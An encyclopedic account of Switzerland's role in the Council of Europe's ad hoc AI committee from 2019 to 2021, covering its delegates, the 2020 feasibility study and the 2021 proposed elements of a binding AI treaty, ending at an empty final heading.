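# Switzerland in the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), 2019–2021

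## The committee and the Swiss delegation, 2019

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) was an intergovernmental committee of the Council of Europe. Between 2019 and 2021 it studied whether Europe needed a legal framework for artificial intelligence (AI) and what it might contain. Switzerland sent officials from three ministries and held a seat on the committee's Bureau, the small elected group that prepared its meetings. The committee's work led to the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024.

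### The Council of Europe and Switzerland

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949. Switzerland joined in 1963. During CAHAI's life the organisation had 47 member states, including every EU state as well as others such as Russia and Turkey. It is separate from the EU, which can pass laws that bind its members directly. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. Switzerland ratified it in 1974, and since then people have been able to take Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. The organisation's decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies handle everyday business.

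The practical difference for Switzerland is that it has a vote in the Council of Europe but not in the EU, whose rules affect it anyway. *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*, a December 2019 report to the Swiss government from the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SBFI), gives data protection as an example. According to the report, Switzerland had little room for manoeuvre there because a marked departure from the EU standard could obstruct the free flow of data.

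A table of Swiss seats in international AI bodies shows the same pattern. A federal project group, the Projektgruppe «Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz» (2019), compiled it in August 2019. Of the eleven EU processes in the table, Switzerland took part in five, followed one as an observer and stood outside the other five, including the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, which had 52 experts, none of them Swiss. Switzerland took part in all five of the table's Council of Europe entries.

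### A mandate to examine

At a conference in Helsinki in February 2019, the Council of Europe announced that it would look into a binding instrument on AI. On 17 May, again in Helsinki, the Committee of Ministers instructed its Deputies to examine the feasibility and possible content of a legal framework. The Deputies approved CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September, according to a Council of Europe information note (2019), and the public announcement followed a day later in the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019).

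CAHAI's terms of reference gave it until 31 December 2021 to "examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework. This was to cover how people design, develop and use AI, and to build on the organisation's existing standards in its three fields: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The terms left open whether the framework should be binding. The committee had to consult widely and submit a progress report by 31 May 2020. The terms did not allow it to negotiate a treaty. It could make proposals to the Committee of Ministers, which would decide what to do with them. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), was instructed to "establish an international negotiation process", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

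Only member states could vote, and each had one vote even if it sent several officials, under the terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019). The European Union could send a representative without a vote, as could the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See. Switzerland therefore had a vote, while the European Commission attended without one. However, the 28 states then in the EU each had a vote and together outnumbered the other voting members.

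By April 2021, the committee had 129 participating states and organisations, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021). Of these, 47 were voting members. The rest were six observer states (including Israel, which had joined in 2020), 24 other Council of Europe bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and industry associations, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

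The work took place on three levels. The plenary brought everyone together, as a rule twice a year for three days, and took the decisions. The Bureau prepared those meetings and steered the work between them. It had seven members at first and nine from late 2020, when, as the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) notes, Andrei Dinculescu (Romania) and David Leslie (United Kingdom) joined. Below them came three working groups, whose meetings appear in the Council of Europe's *CAHAI*, the committee's own web page:

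- The Policy Development Group first met in September 2020 and prepared the feasibility study.
- The Consultations and Outreach Group first met in October 2020.
- The Legal Frameworks Group first met in February 2021.

None of the three existed in 2019, so the Bureau was the only smaller body in which a delegation could shape the work that year.

### The first plenary, 18–20 November 2019

The committee first met in Strasbourg on 18 November 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), the delegates elected Gregor Strojin, a state secretary in Slovenia's justice ministry, as chair and Peggy Valcke, a Belgian law professor, as vice-chair, both for one-year terms, renewable once. They elected five other Bureau members for the full mandate, which ran until the end of 2021: Siiri Aulik (Estonia), Marco Bellezza (Italy), Marine Kettani (France), Wolfgang Teves (Germany)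 and Thomas Schneider (Switzerland). Schneider was the only one of the seven from outside the EU.

The committee spent most of the three days on presentations and on discussing what the future feasibility study should cover. Speakers from the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Russia described their national approaches; Switzerland was not among them. The plenary then told the Bureau to map the AI work already under way in international organisations, the existing legal instruments, and the risks and opportunities of AI for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. After the mapping, the committee would consider whether to define AI and what kind of legal framework would suit it.

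The new Bureau first met on 19 November, with Schneider present and only Bellezza absent. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019), its members discussed an outline for the study and agreed to return to it in January with a draft. They put off any decision on working groups until the committee had a clear roadmap. They also drew up criteria for choosing among the outside organisations that wanted observer status: how representative an organisation was, what it could contribute, and whether it had worked with the Council of Europe or similar bodies before. The plenary adopted these criteria almost word for word the next day, which suggests that Bureau members had some influence over the committee's decisions.

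Russia evidently valued access to the Bureau. On the same day, its delegation sent a letter asking for a "special status" that would let it attend Bureau meetings at its own expense, and offering to head a working group. The Bureau asked the organisation's lawyers for an opinion. On 20 November, after receiving that advice, the plenary agreed in principle that other member states could attend Bureau meetings at their own expense and without a vote. It admitted Russia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Spain and the Netherlands to the January meeting. After that, only his vote and permanent place set Schneider apart from these guests.

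### Three officials from three ministries

The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) has three names under Switzerland:

- Thomas Schneider, ambassador, deputy director of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) and its head of international relations. OFCOM belongs to the ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications.
- Roger Dubach, ambassador, deputy director of the foreign ministry's Directorate of Public International Law. His division dealt with public international law, treaties and relations with neighbouring states.
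- Monique Cossali Sauvain, head of the unit for legislative projects and methods at the Federal Office of Justice, in the ministry of justice and police.

Judging by the delegates' job titles, the Swiss government seems to have staffed the delegation in case the talks led to a binding instrument. Schneider knew the subject and the international forums. Dubach's directorate could judge what form an international instrument might take and what it would bind Switzerland to do. Cossali Sauvain's unit dealt with domestic legislation, which a treaty would have to fit. It is hard to see why a government would send a treaty lawyer and a legislative lawyer to discuss ethics guidelines alone.

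Germany and Finland, like Switzerland, sent officials from three ministries in the capital, while Denmark, Sweden and Romania sent only staff from their missions in Strasbourg. The same three Swiss ministries had covered the Helsinki conference in February, where Cossali Sauvain was the justice office's contact. Switzerland was treating CAHAI more as a matter of law and communications policy than of research. SBFI, the research secretariat, sent nobody to Strasbourg, though it was leading the government's general report on AI and was responsible for most of the EU processes in the project group's table.

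Schneider had spent most of his career in this kind of diplomacy. *Thomas Schneider*, a short OECD biography for a conference, says he has coordinated the Swiss follow-up to the UN World Summit on the Information Society since 2003. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names. In that role he negotiated the compromise among governments on the "IANA stewardship transition", the biggest reform in the ICANN system. He also organised the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Geneva in December 2017. This experience was useful on a committee of 47 governments with quite different ideas about regulating technology, and the CAI later elected him its chair.

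Schneider was on the participants' list twice, as a Swiss delegate and as the representative of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), another Council of Europe committee. He chaired the CDMSI in 2018 and 2019 and was its vice-chair for the next two years. An expert group under the CDMSI had already drafted a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in February 2019. Schneider could vote and speak for his government as a Swiss delegate, but as the CDMSI's representative he spoke for a committee of many states and had no vote.

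### The Swiss view of AI rules

Two federal documents show what the Swiss administration thought about international AI rules at this time. Neither is a negotiating position for CAHAI.

The Projektgruppe «Internationale Gremien und künstliche Intelligenz» (2019) wrote the earlier paper, which contains the table of Swiss seats, and SBFI published it. The paper is dated 15 August 2019, four weeks before CAHAI existed. The group called for a balanced approach to regulation that leaves room for innovation and ensures that AI develops responsibly, with democratic legitimacy and in line with human rights. It wanted companies, civil society and technical experts involved in the decisions alongside states. It was sceptical of self-regulation because it saw a democratic deficit in ethical standards that global technology companies write for themselves. It also acknowledged that Switzerland, as a small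 state, finds it harder and harder to enforce its own rules, which makes international cooperation more important.

The group described the dispute over binding rules without taking a side. It wrote that the EU and some of its members wanted legally binding regulation, while others warned that too much or too strict regulation could harm innovation and the freedom of expression and of the media. It found it impossible to foresee whether states would agree in the short or medium term on binding norms that went beyond basic principles.

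The later document is the general report already mentioned, *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*. An interdepartmental working group that included Schneider wrote it under SBFI's chairmanship, on a mandate from the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government. According to *Swiss strategy on AI development a positive step forward*, the Federal Council took note of the report (a weaker step than adopting it) on 13 December 2019, three weeks after the first plenary.

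The working group repeated the call for a balanced approach and added that international rules should respect the differences between states' policies as far as possible. It saw no need for fundamental changes to Swiss law. Swiss legal principles are mostly technology-neutral, meaning that they apply to an act whatever tool is used, and the group thought they could cope with AI for now, though it warned that this judgement could change quickly. According to the SBFI report, the group did see a need for action on international law. It asked the foreign ministry to study, by the end of 2020, how international AI rules come about, when they amount to international law, and how Switzerland should position itself. The task went to the Directorate of Public International Law, where Dubach was deputy director.

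When its delegates joined the talks in Strasbourg, Switzerland had principles but no published view on whether AI needed a binding treaty. Its officials were about to ask for the study that might provide such a view. The Swiss Federal Administration warned only in a later report that major discrepancies between Swiss law and international rules would hurt the country's access to global AI markets and supply chains.

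The working group also named the "Plateforme Tripartite" as a place where the ministries could agree on a common position. OFCOM had set up this network for the UN information society summit. It was open to anyone interested, and its administrative committee of federal officials could coordinate Swiss positions in international bodies when necessary.

### Reading the meeting reports

It is much harder to establish whether the delegates argued for any of this inside CAHAI. The agenda of the first plenary included a round of statements by member states on the mandate and the expected results, so Switzerland had the chance to speak. The secretariat wrote the Council of Europe report and summarised the discussion as points from "various delegations". Delegations wanted the study to avoid duplicating EU and OECD work, for instance, and thought that the most suitable legal framework needed more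 reflection. Both points would fit the Swiss papers well, but they would also fit the views of many other governments, so they cannot be attributed to Switzerland on that basis. The Bureau's reports don't help either, because the secretariat wrote them in the name of the Bureau as a whole.

The secretariat did not name speakers consistently. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), on the plenary of July 2020, attributes remarks by name to Russia, Germany and the United States, and lists Turkey, Germany, the Netherlands and Romania as the member states that spoke about their domestic AI policies. It attributes many other views only to "CAHAI members". A named remark is therefore good evidence of a national position, but the absence of a country's name is weak evidence that its delegate was silent, since the secretariat may have summarised the delegate's remarks anonymously.

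At the same July plenary, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university, presented a study of ethical guidelines on AI as independent experts. Their conclusions are not the Swiss government's.

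## The feasibility study of 2020

CAHAI's main task in 2020 was to write the feasibility study required by its mandate. The committee spent the first half of the year gathering material and did most of the drafting between September and December, entirely by videoconference.

### From the mappings to a draft

The Bureau met in January and March to prepare the ground. The committee had planned its second plenary for 11–13 March in Strasbourg but postponed it, according to the Council of Europe's *Plenary Meetings*, and met online on 6–8 July instead. There, independent experts presented the mappings that the first plenary had asked for. The Council of Europe's report on the July meeting summarises their findings:

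- Catelijne Muller, president of the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence (ALLAI), examined the effects of AI on human rights. She thought the existing protection was robust but not completely fit for purpose. Before permitting a risky application, she argued, governments should ask a "Question Zero": do we want it at all?
- Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino reviewed the binding international instruments. He recommended a new binding instrument with common principles and some specific provisions, with non-binding texts for individual sectors.
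- Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, the two ETH Zurich researchers, reviewed ethical guidelines. Many of these converged on principles such as transparency, justice and privacy, but only just over half of the documents mentioned human rights.

Mantelero's model is close to the one the committee settled on five months later.

The Policy Development Group took over in September. Wolfgang Teves of the German justice ministry and Zoltán Turbék of the Hungarian foreign ministry chaired it together. The Council of Europe's report on the group's first meeting lists members from 19 states and observers including the United States, Facebook and the campaign group Access Now. Nathalie Smuha, a law researcher at KU Leuven who had coordinated the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, took part as an independent expert.

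The group set up a sub-group with two lead drafters for each chapter except those on scope and on the Council of Europe's own work, which it left to the secretariat. Observers could also draft, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, worked on chapters 3, 7 and 8.

The group reviewed a full draft on 15–16 October and gave its members until 18 October to send further comments. The wider committee was to receive the text formally on 23 November. More than 200 people joined the December plenary, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020), and the committee adopted the study unanimously on 17 December.

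### What the committee meant by AI

CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020) used "AI" as a blanket term for many techniques, from systems that follow hand-written rules to machine learning. The committee wanted a future legal framework to be technology-neutral and to cover any automated decision-making that can affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A very precise definition might soon be out of date, and a vague one would let states apply the rules differently. The committee also had a precedent in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which does not define biomedicine either.

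A few members still wanted a tighter definition. The committee recorded their view in a footnote and suggested that the Legal Frameworks Group consider it. The question came up again at the December plenary, where Slovenia recommended the OECD's definition as a starting point and Japan pointed out that it is hard to regulate something one cannot define. The chair, Gregor Strojin, proposed keeping the text as it was and returning to the question in 2021.

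### The case for rules specific to AI

The committee gave three reasons for treating AI differently from other technologies.

1. **Scale.** An AI system can process far more data than people can, and much faster, so it can spread an existing bias widely. Even a low error rate matters at this scale. If a system makes a wrong decision in 0.1% of cases and a government applies it to five million people, it will get 5,000 of them wrong.
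2. **Opacity.** Often not even the developers can trace how a system reached its result. Many different companies and authorities may also have had a hand in it, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for any harm.
3. **Feedback.** Some systems learn from the results of their own decisions. If those decisions were biased, retraining can reinforce the bias, and the fault may be difficult to detect.

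These reasons apply more strongly to machine learning than to the full range of systems the committee counted as "AI". A simple rule-based system needn't be opaque, and it doesn't retrain itself. The committee allowed for this by attributing opacity to "many" systems and feedback to "certain" systems. It also said the list was open to change.

The committee then examined the rights at stake under the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter. For example, software that predicts reoffending from a suspect's address or income can undermine the right to a fair trial, and tracking people by their faces or gait can violate their privacy. It also listed benefits, such as better medical diagnosis and the detection of bias in human decisions.

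The committee found that existing human rights and data protection law applied to AI but did not adequately secure human oversight, technical robustness or transparency. The law's provisions were also so general that people could not easily tell what they required of an AI system.

According to the Council of Europe's report on the December plenary, the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel found the analysis of legal gaps unclear and wanted a more thorough one. This was a serious objection, because the argument for a new treaty depends on existing treaties being inadequate. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights disagreed with the three countries and cited its own new report, which had also found gaps.

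### Nine principles, with rights and duties

In chapter 7 the committee set out what a legal framework might contain, under nine principles:

- human dignity
- prevention of harm
- human freedom and autonomy
- non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity
- transparency and explainability
- data protection and privacy
- accountability and responsibility
- democracy
- the rule of law

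For each principle, the study proposed rights for individuals and obligations for states. Under the principle of transparency, for example, people should be able to know about an AI system that affects them and understand its effect. If an authority used such a system to help decide who receives a social benefit, an applicant should have the right to learn that it played a substantial part in the decision and to receive a meaningful explanation of how it works. The state would have to require developers and users of such systems to keep them traceable and provide the necessary information. It would also have to publish information about the systems it uses in public services.

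Several governments thought the chapter mixed established rights with new ones. The Netherlands and Sweden asked the committee to separate the two, and the Netherlands wanted a justification for every new right. It also wanted exceptions so that authorities could keep automating routine decisions. Finland thought the chapter neglected economic and social rights, and doubted that liability for damage was a human rights issue. Russia wanted the whole chapter in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Strojin reminded the meeting that the Legal Frameworks Group would develop the chapter in any case.

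The committee also argued about "red lines", uses of AI that states should not allow. In October the drafting group decided to rewrite a passage that listed examples, because some members preferred a general rule against applications that breach human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In December Russia proposed dropping red lines in favour of assessing the risk of each application in context. Most participants supported red lines but disagreed about whether to add "green lines" for beneficial uses. The committee took up red lines again in 2021.

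### Four legal routes

Chapter 8 is about the legal form. The committee considered four main options, each with obvious drawbacks.

**A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights** would add rights concerning AI that people could enforce at the European Court of Human Rights. It would also be a strong political statement. But a protocol could state the rights only in general terms, without detailed requirements for developers or authorities. States outside the Council of Europe could not join it, and the Court already had a heavy caseload.

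The main candidates for amendment were Convention 108+, on data protection, and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Both already had committees to follow their application, but their subjects are narrower than AI. Ireland noted that the Budapest Convention deals with criminal offences, so even an amended version would not cover harmful uses of AI that are not crimes. The representative of the data protection convention's committee spoke in favour of a separate AI instrument, which weakens the case for relying on that convention.

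**A new convention or framework convention.** A convention usually lays down specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets broader principles that states carry out through their own laws. The committee could tailor either to AI, and countries outside Europe could join. Germany argued that only a new instrument would provide legal certainty. But treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and a rigid one could be out of date by the time it takes effect. The Netherlands warned of overlapping rules and unnecessary administrative work. It suggested working from the bottom up, so that governments could first learn which rules they needed and whether these should be general or specific to each sector.

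Non-binding recommendations and guidelines are quicker to write, easier to revise, and can cover a single sector in detail, but nobody has to follow them. Ienca and Vayena also found that many guidelines left out human rights, which was another reason not to rely on them alone.

The drafting group had already chosen to combine a binding treaty with non-binding texts at its October meeting. The Council of Europe's report on that meeting describes a "mother convention" or framework convention, with the other texts added wherever states or companies needed more guidance. The combination is attractive because the treaty would hold the principles, which should change little, while the other texts could be adapted as the technology changed.

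Despite that agreement, the full committee remained divided in December. The Netherlands, Sweden and the observer states Canada and Israel wanted the study to present the options as alternatives without recommending one. Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia supported a binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding ones. Russia's position was not entirely consistent, since it had also asked for a neutral conclusion and thought it too early to choose a framework convention.

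Sweden asked for more open wording, and the committee agreed as a compromise to work on the elements of an "appropriate legal framework", which could include a binding instrument as well as non-binding ones. This was weaker than what the drafting group had agreed in October. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that doubted the need for one could both vote for this text, so the unanimous vote is better evidence that they wanted to continue the work than that they supported a treaty.

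### Making the rules work

A legal framework would also need ways to check that people followed it. In chapter 9 the committee described five kinds of mechanism:

- human rights due diligence, including an assessment of a system's likely effects on people's rights
- certification and quality labels
- audits
- regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision
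- continuous automated monitoring of systems in use

In September, the drafting group had discussed a division of labour in which the international instrument would set general principles and offer guidance on these mechanisms, and each state would decide how to run its own. Members wanted the burden on operators to be proportionate to the risk. They also wanted verification to continue throughout a system's life, since one that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it passed its first test.

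Russia objected to a European body that would certify all AI systems, and to a proposed benchmarking institute. It argued that uses of AI vary too much for common standards and that states should choose their own forms of oversight. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an observer, replied that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already benchmarked facial recognition systems.

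### What Switzerland contributed

Switzerland was closer to the drafting than most delegations because it had a member, Thomas Schneider, on the Policy Development Group. He is on the participants' lists for the September and October meetings, which gave him a chance to influence the text before the full committee saw it. The reports on the two meetings record no remark by him or by Switzerland.

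Access to the Bureau, on which he sat, also became a little more restricted. In July Russia asked the plenary to let additional states attend the next Bureau meeting, as it had done in 2019. The Czech Republic objected, and without consensus the committee could not invite them. More governments gained places later that year, through election. In December the plenary asked the Bureau to coordinate the three working groups' preparations for a public consultation in 2021.

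The delegation had grown from three people to five by December. Jürg Lindenmann, an adviser in the foreign ministry's Directorate of Public International Law, and Livia Walpen, a senior policy adviser at OFCOM, had joined the three officials from 2019.

The plenary reports name Switzerland several times. In July its representative asked CAHAI to link its work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to consider both the differing interpretations of existing standards and the possible need for new ones. The representative added that regulation must create trust, without which there is no innovation. This is consistent with the balanced approach in the Swiss papers of 2019, but it supports regulation somewhat more strongly by presenting it as a condition of innovation.

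The December statements were more specific. Switzerland joined Finland and Germany in stressing that binding and non-binding instruments complement each other. It said that the chapter showed the gaps in existing law reasonably well, given the limits on the study's length, whereas the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel wanted more analysis. The secretariat listed Switzerland neither among the five states that supported a binding instrument nor among the four that wanted a neutral conclusion. At most, one can conclude that Switzerland accepted that there were gaps and was open to a treaty as part of the answer; it did not commit itself to one on the record.

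Switzerland also doubted that the committee could agree on a clear definition of AI, because the field was changing so fast. It suggested describing the features of the technologies that the instrument should cover, and thought that terms such as "automated decision-making procedures" might be easier to define. An unnamed delegation had made a similar suggestion in the drafting group in September, citing the terminology of the CDMSI, where Schneider was vice-chair. The similarity is not enough to identify that delegation as Switzerland, because in December the Netherlands also suggested defining automated decision-making. The adopted study refers to "automated decision-making systems more generally", but that wording was probably in the draft before Switzerland spoke, since Strojin had proposed leaving the definition alone.

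Switzerland also wanted CAHAI's future work to include further study of AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law, and of what compliance would require in those areas. Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director, had made much the same criticism of the October draft. With Estonia, Switzerland also asked for more information about the next steps and the working groups' mandates for 2021.

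## Drafting the possible elements, 2021

In 2021 CAHAI turned the feasibility study into a list of what a legal framework on AI could contain. The Legal Frameworks Group did most of the work at five online meetings between February and November. The Policy Development Group wrote two chapters, on impact assessment and on AI in the public sector. The committee adopted the list, known as the "possible elements", at its last plenary, which ended on 2 December.

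### The Legal Frameworks Group and its Swiss members

The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference of the Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG)* allowed member states to name up to 20 experts to the group and let interested observers join as well. The Council's *Nominations Received for the Working Group* (2021) lists nominations from 22 states. Switzerland nominated Roger Dubach. The participants' lists show him only at the first of the five meetings, but two colleagues attended all of them.

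| Delegate | Office | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Dubach | Directorate of Public International Law, foreign ministry (deputy director) | February |
| Dominique Keller | Directorate of Public International Law | February |
| Jürg Lindenmann | Directorate of Public International Law (adviser) | All five |
| Thomas Schneider | OFCOM (deputy director) | All five |
| Bertrand Bise | Federal Office of Justice (deputy head of the legislative projects unit) | April, May–June |

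The same three ministries as in 2019 therefore took part, but the justice office was absent when the group went through the final paper in September and November. It also had nobody at the July plenary. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) lists the Swiss delegates there as Dubach, Lindenmann and Boris Inderbitzin from the directorate, and Schneider and Livia Walpen from OFCOM. The international lawyers seem to have done most of the work, which makes sense for a paper about a possible treaty. The justice office may still have commented in writing, as all members could.

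At the first meeting, the group elected Peggy Valcke of Belgium and Riccardo Villa of the Italian foreign ministry as co-chairs over a third candidate, Mia Spolander of Finland. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions and Abridged Report* (2021), the group also agreed to write provisions suitable for a binding treaty, which the Committee of Ministers could adapt if it preferred a non-binding text.

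### Seven sub-groups and a mock-up

The group split into seven sub-groups. Valcke and Villa (2021), in *Progress Report*, list their final subjects:

1. scope and basic principles
2. human value, dignity, autonomy and freedoms
3. non-discrimination, gender equality, fairness and diversity
4. democracy, the rule of law and the right to a fair trial
5. accountability and transparency
6. red lines
7. cooperation, compliance and follow-up

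Spain and Turkey led the sub-group on red lines, and Russia and the United Kingdom led the one on compliance. It is not clear who led the other five. At the April meeting Gregor Strojin, CAHAI's chair, thanked their ten lead coordinators, but the Council of Europe's report does not name them. Switzerland may have been among them, since it had volunteered for similar work before. The Council of Europe's *Sub-Group drafting process*, a chart that allocates the chapters of the feasibility study, lists Switzerland and Hungary as lead drafters of one chapter and Switzerland as a contributor to three others.

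In April the group asked the secretariat to merge the work of the first five sub-groups into a single set of "model provisions", written like the articles of a treaty. Nathalie Smuha, the independent expert from the feasibility study, could help the secretariat. According to Valcke and Villa, the format helped members see how the elements would fit together in a legal text. But CAHAI had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and delegates might start haggling over the wording. Council of Europe officials therefore called the document a "mock-up" and repeatedly told the group that it was not a draft convention.

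Most delegations were satisfied with the model provisions when they discussed them on 1 June, though some questioned whether everything had to go into one document while delegations still disagreed on parts of it. By September the secretariat had prepared a descriptive paper without treaty language. Strojin compared it to a "grocery list" for the later negotiators, according to the Council of Europe's report on the September meeting.

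The model provisions were confidential. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records that the December plenary decided to pass the working groups' material to the CAI but not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a passage in the final paper to the delegation that proposed it.

### The public consultation

While the sub-groups were drafting, the committee also consulted outside organisations from 31 March to 9 May 2021. The consultation was open to institutions, not individuals, and its results were to serve the Legal Frameworks Group as a "non-binding support tool", according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*.

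The committee received 260 replies: 80 from civil society, 73 from the public sector, 53 from academia, 50 from the private sector and 4 from the internet's technical community. Of these, 234 came from Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), an article by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL's legal adviser Francesca Fanucci took part in the Legal Frameworks Group on behalf of international NGOs.

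The Consultations and Outreach Group, which had no Swiss member on its participants' list, discussed the results in June. The Council of Europe's report on that meeting gives the main ones:

- There was much support for binding rules, especially for high-risk uses, and self-regulation did not seem sufficient.
- Facial recognition and the scoring of individuals caused the most concern. There was no clear majority for or against a ban on facial recognition, but there was broad agreement on human oversight and strong safeguards.
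- Respondents considered human dignity the most important principle to protect.
- They often wanted developers or operators to have to show that a system does not harm people.

The respondents were organisations that chose to answer a questionnaire taking up to 90 minutes, so their views do not measure public opinion. Their answers gave the drafters some support for a binding treaty but were less help on facial recognition, on which respondents were as divided as the governments were on bans in general.

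### What the delegations disagreed about

The secretariat attributed most of the arguments that follow to "some delegations" or "certain members". It did not connect any of them with Switzerland.

**Bans or mitigation.** The group argued about red lines from its first meeting to its last. In February some delegations considered red lines a key task for the committee, while others wanted any ban to depend on the circumstances and to be necessary and proportionate. The disagreement was sharper by the end of May. Some delegations wanted states always to consider a ban or a temporary halt when a risk was unacceptable, while others believed that measures to reduce the risk could be enough even in extreme cases, according to the Council of Europe's report on the third meeting.

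The main example was social scoring, the rating of people on their behaviour or personal characteristics. Some delegations wanted to ban or suspend it. Others replied that it might have benefits and that a risk assessment should determine where these outweighed the risks. The group also had to choose between general criteria, which each state would translate into its own law, and a common list of problematic applications. A list is clearer, but it goes out of date faster and governments have to agree on every item.

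In September the members decided to set out criteria instead of naming examples. In November they partly reversed this decision and added certain uses of biometrics and social scoring, as the Council of Europe's report on the last meeting shows. They chose general examples they could agree on and left out more specific ones, such as the targeting of children.

The secretariat's model provisions had left each state to decide which applications were high-risk, under criteria in national law. The alternative was to name the high-risk applications in the treaty. National discretion would let governments adapt the rules to their own legal systems, but the same software could then be high-risk in one country and not in another. At the July plenary, every delegation that spoke on the question wanted clear common criteria. There was also a call for balanced, nuanced assessments.

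Some delegations doubted that states would have the money or the skilled staff for several new AI supervisory authorities. Some suggested giving the job to existing bodies, and others found the whole proposal for new authorities premature, burdensome and costly and preferred to exchange good and bad practices. The group did agree that a body supervising the public sector's use of AI must be independent of that sector. In September it replaced the "establishment" of authorities with their "designation", which would let a state use a body it already had, but the final paper uses both words.

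**Civil liability.** In June the group ruled out criminal liability for developers and users of AI, but it could not settle who should pay compensation for damage. In July some delegations regarded this as a matter for national law, while others thought a common framework would add value. In September some members proposed reversing the burden of proof to protect consumers, so that the company would have to show it was not at fault. Many respondents to the consultation had asked for something similar. Other members objected, and the group kept the wording open.

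National defence is outside the Council of Europe's remit under its Statute, so the argument over military uses was about "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Some delegations wanted to exclude these systems because the two uses are hard to separate. Others wanted to cover the civilian side, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by citing a military purpose. The secretariat noted that surveillance and the work of security services do not necessarily fall outside the organisation's remit. In November some delegations proposed leaving dual use to the Committee of Ministers.

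Russia was the only state whose objections the secretariat recorded by name at the November meeting. Russia reserved its position on dual use, red lines, sustainability, the independence of supervisory bodies and a reference to the chapter on the public sector. The report contains no Swiss reservation, so Switzerland seems to have accepted the group's text, as the other states did. Its position in the earlier arguments cannot be inferred from this.

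### What the committee proposed

The plenary amended the text and adopted it unanimously. Russia added a statement that the two chapters by the Policy Development Group should be read in line with the rest, and that Russia saw no evident need for another instrument on the public sector. The text is in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022).

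The main recommendation was a legally binding transversal instrument, which binding or non-binding sectoral texts could supplement. A year earlier, the committee had agreed only that a legal framework "could include" a binding instrument. In the meantime, the foreign ministers had indicated that they might want one, which probably made it easier for hesitant governments to agree. The unanimous vote did not commit any government to sign a treaty, but it is stronger evidence of support for one than the 2020 vote.

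The treaty would cover the design, development and application of AI by public authorities and private companies, focusing on systems that may threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would not cover national defence. The committee left dual use and national security for the negotiators to consider. It wanted non-European states to be able to join, and pointed out that the Budapest Convention had 66 parties and the data protection convention 55, many of them outside the Council of Europe.

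The treaty should also define "artificial intelligence system", precisely enough for legal certainty but abstractly enough to remain valid as the technology changes. The committee did not write the definition, although the Legal Frameworks Group had agreed that the OECD's could serve as a basis. Switzerland had doubted in December 2020 that a clear definition was possible.

**Risk classes and bans.** States would classify systems by a common method, for example as low, high or unacceptable risk. The treaty should allow a full or partial ban or moratorium for unacceptable risks, but only if an objective assessment finds such a risk and no other feasible measure would work equally well. States should be able to lift a ban once the risk has fallen enough. The committee mentioned biometric systems that identify or categorise people or infer their emotions, particularly if they lead to mass surveillance,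 and social scoring that determines access to essential services. It wrote that these "may require particular attention", with possible exceptions, but did not call for banning them. Supporters of red lines got the possibility of a ban and two examples, and supporters of mitigation got a demanding test that a government must meet before imposing one.

**Safeguards.** Some requirements, such as transparency, would apply to every system, because several members had argued that no AI application is free of risk. Further duties would increase with the risk. Wherever AI makes or informs a decision that affects someone's legal rights or other significant interests, that person should have at least:

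- the right to an effective remedy before a national authority, which could be a court
- the right to know that AI is part of the decision-making process
- the right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and to choose a human instead of or in addition to it

National law could make exceptions where they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The committee also wanted protection for whistle-blowers.

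In the public sector, the treaty would concentrate on law enforcement, the courts and public administration. People should have a right to human review of decisions made or informed by AI, and to meaningful information about its role, unless overriding legitimate grounds prevent this. Companies acting for an authority would have to meet the same standards. The committee kept the rules for public administration general and left health care, education and social benefits to sectoral texts, as the July plenary had preferred.

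**Supervision.** States would establish or designate independent authorities with enough money, staff and expertise. The states would cooperate with one another and set up a "committee of the parties" to support the treaty's implementation. The Legal Frameworks Group had changed "oversee" to "support" in September, so any international control would probably be light.

### The impact assessment

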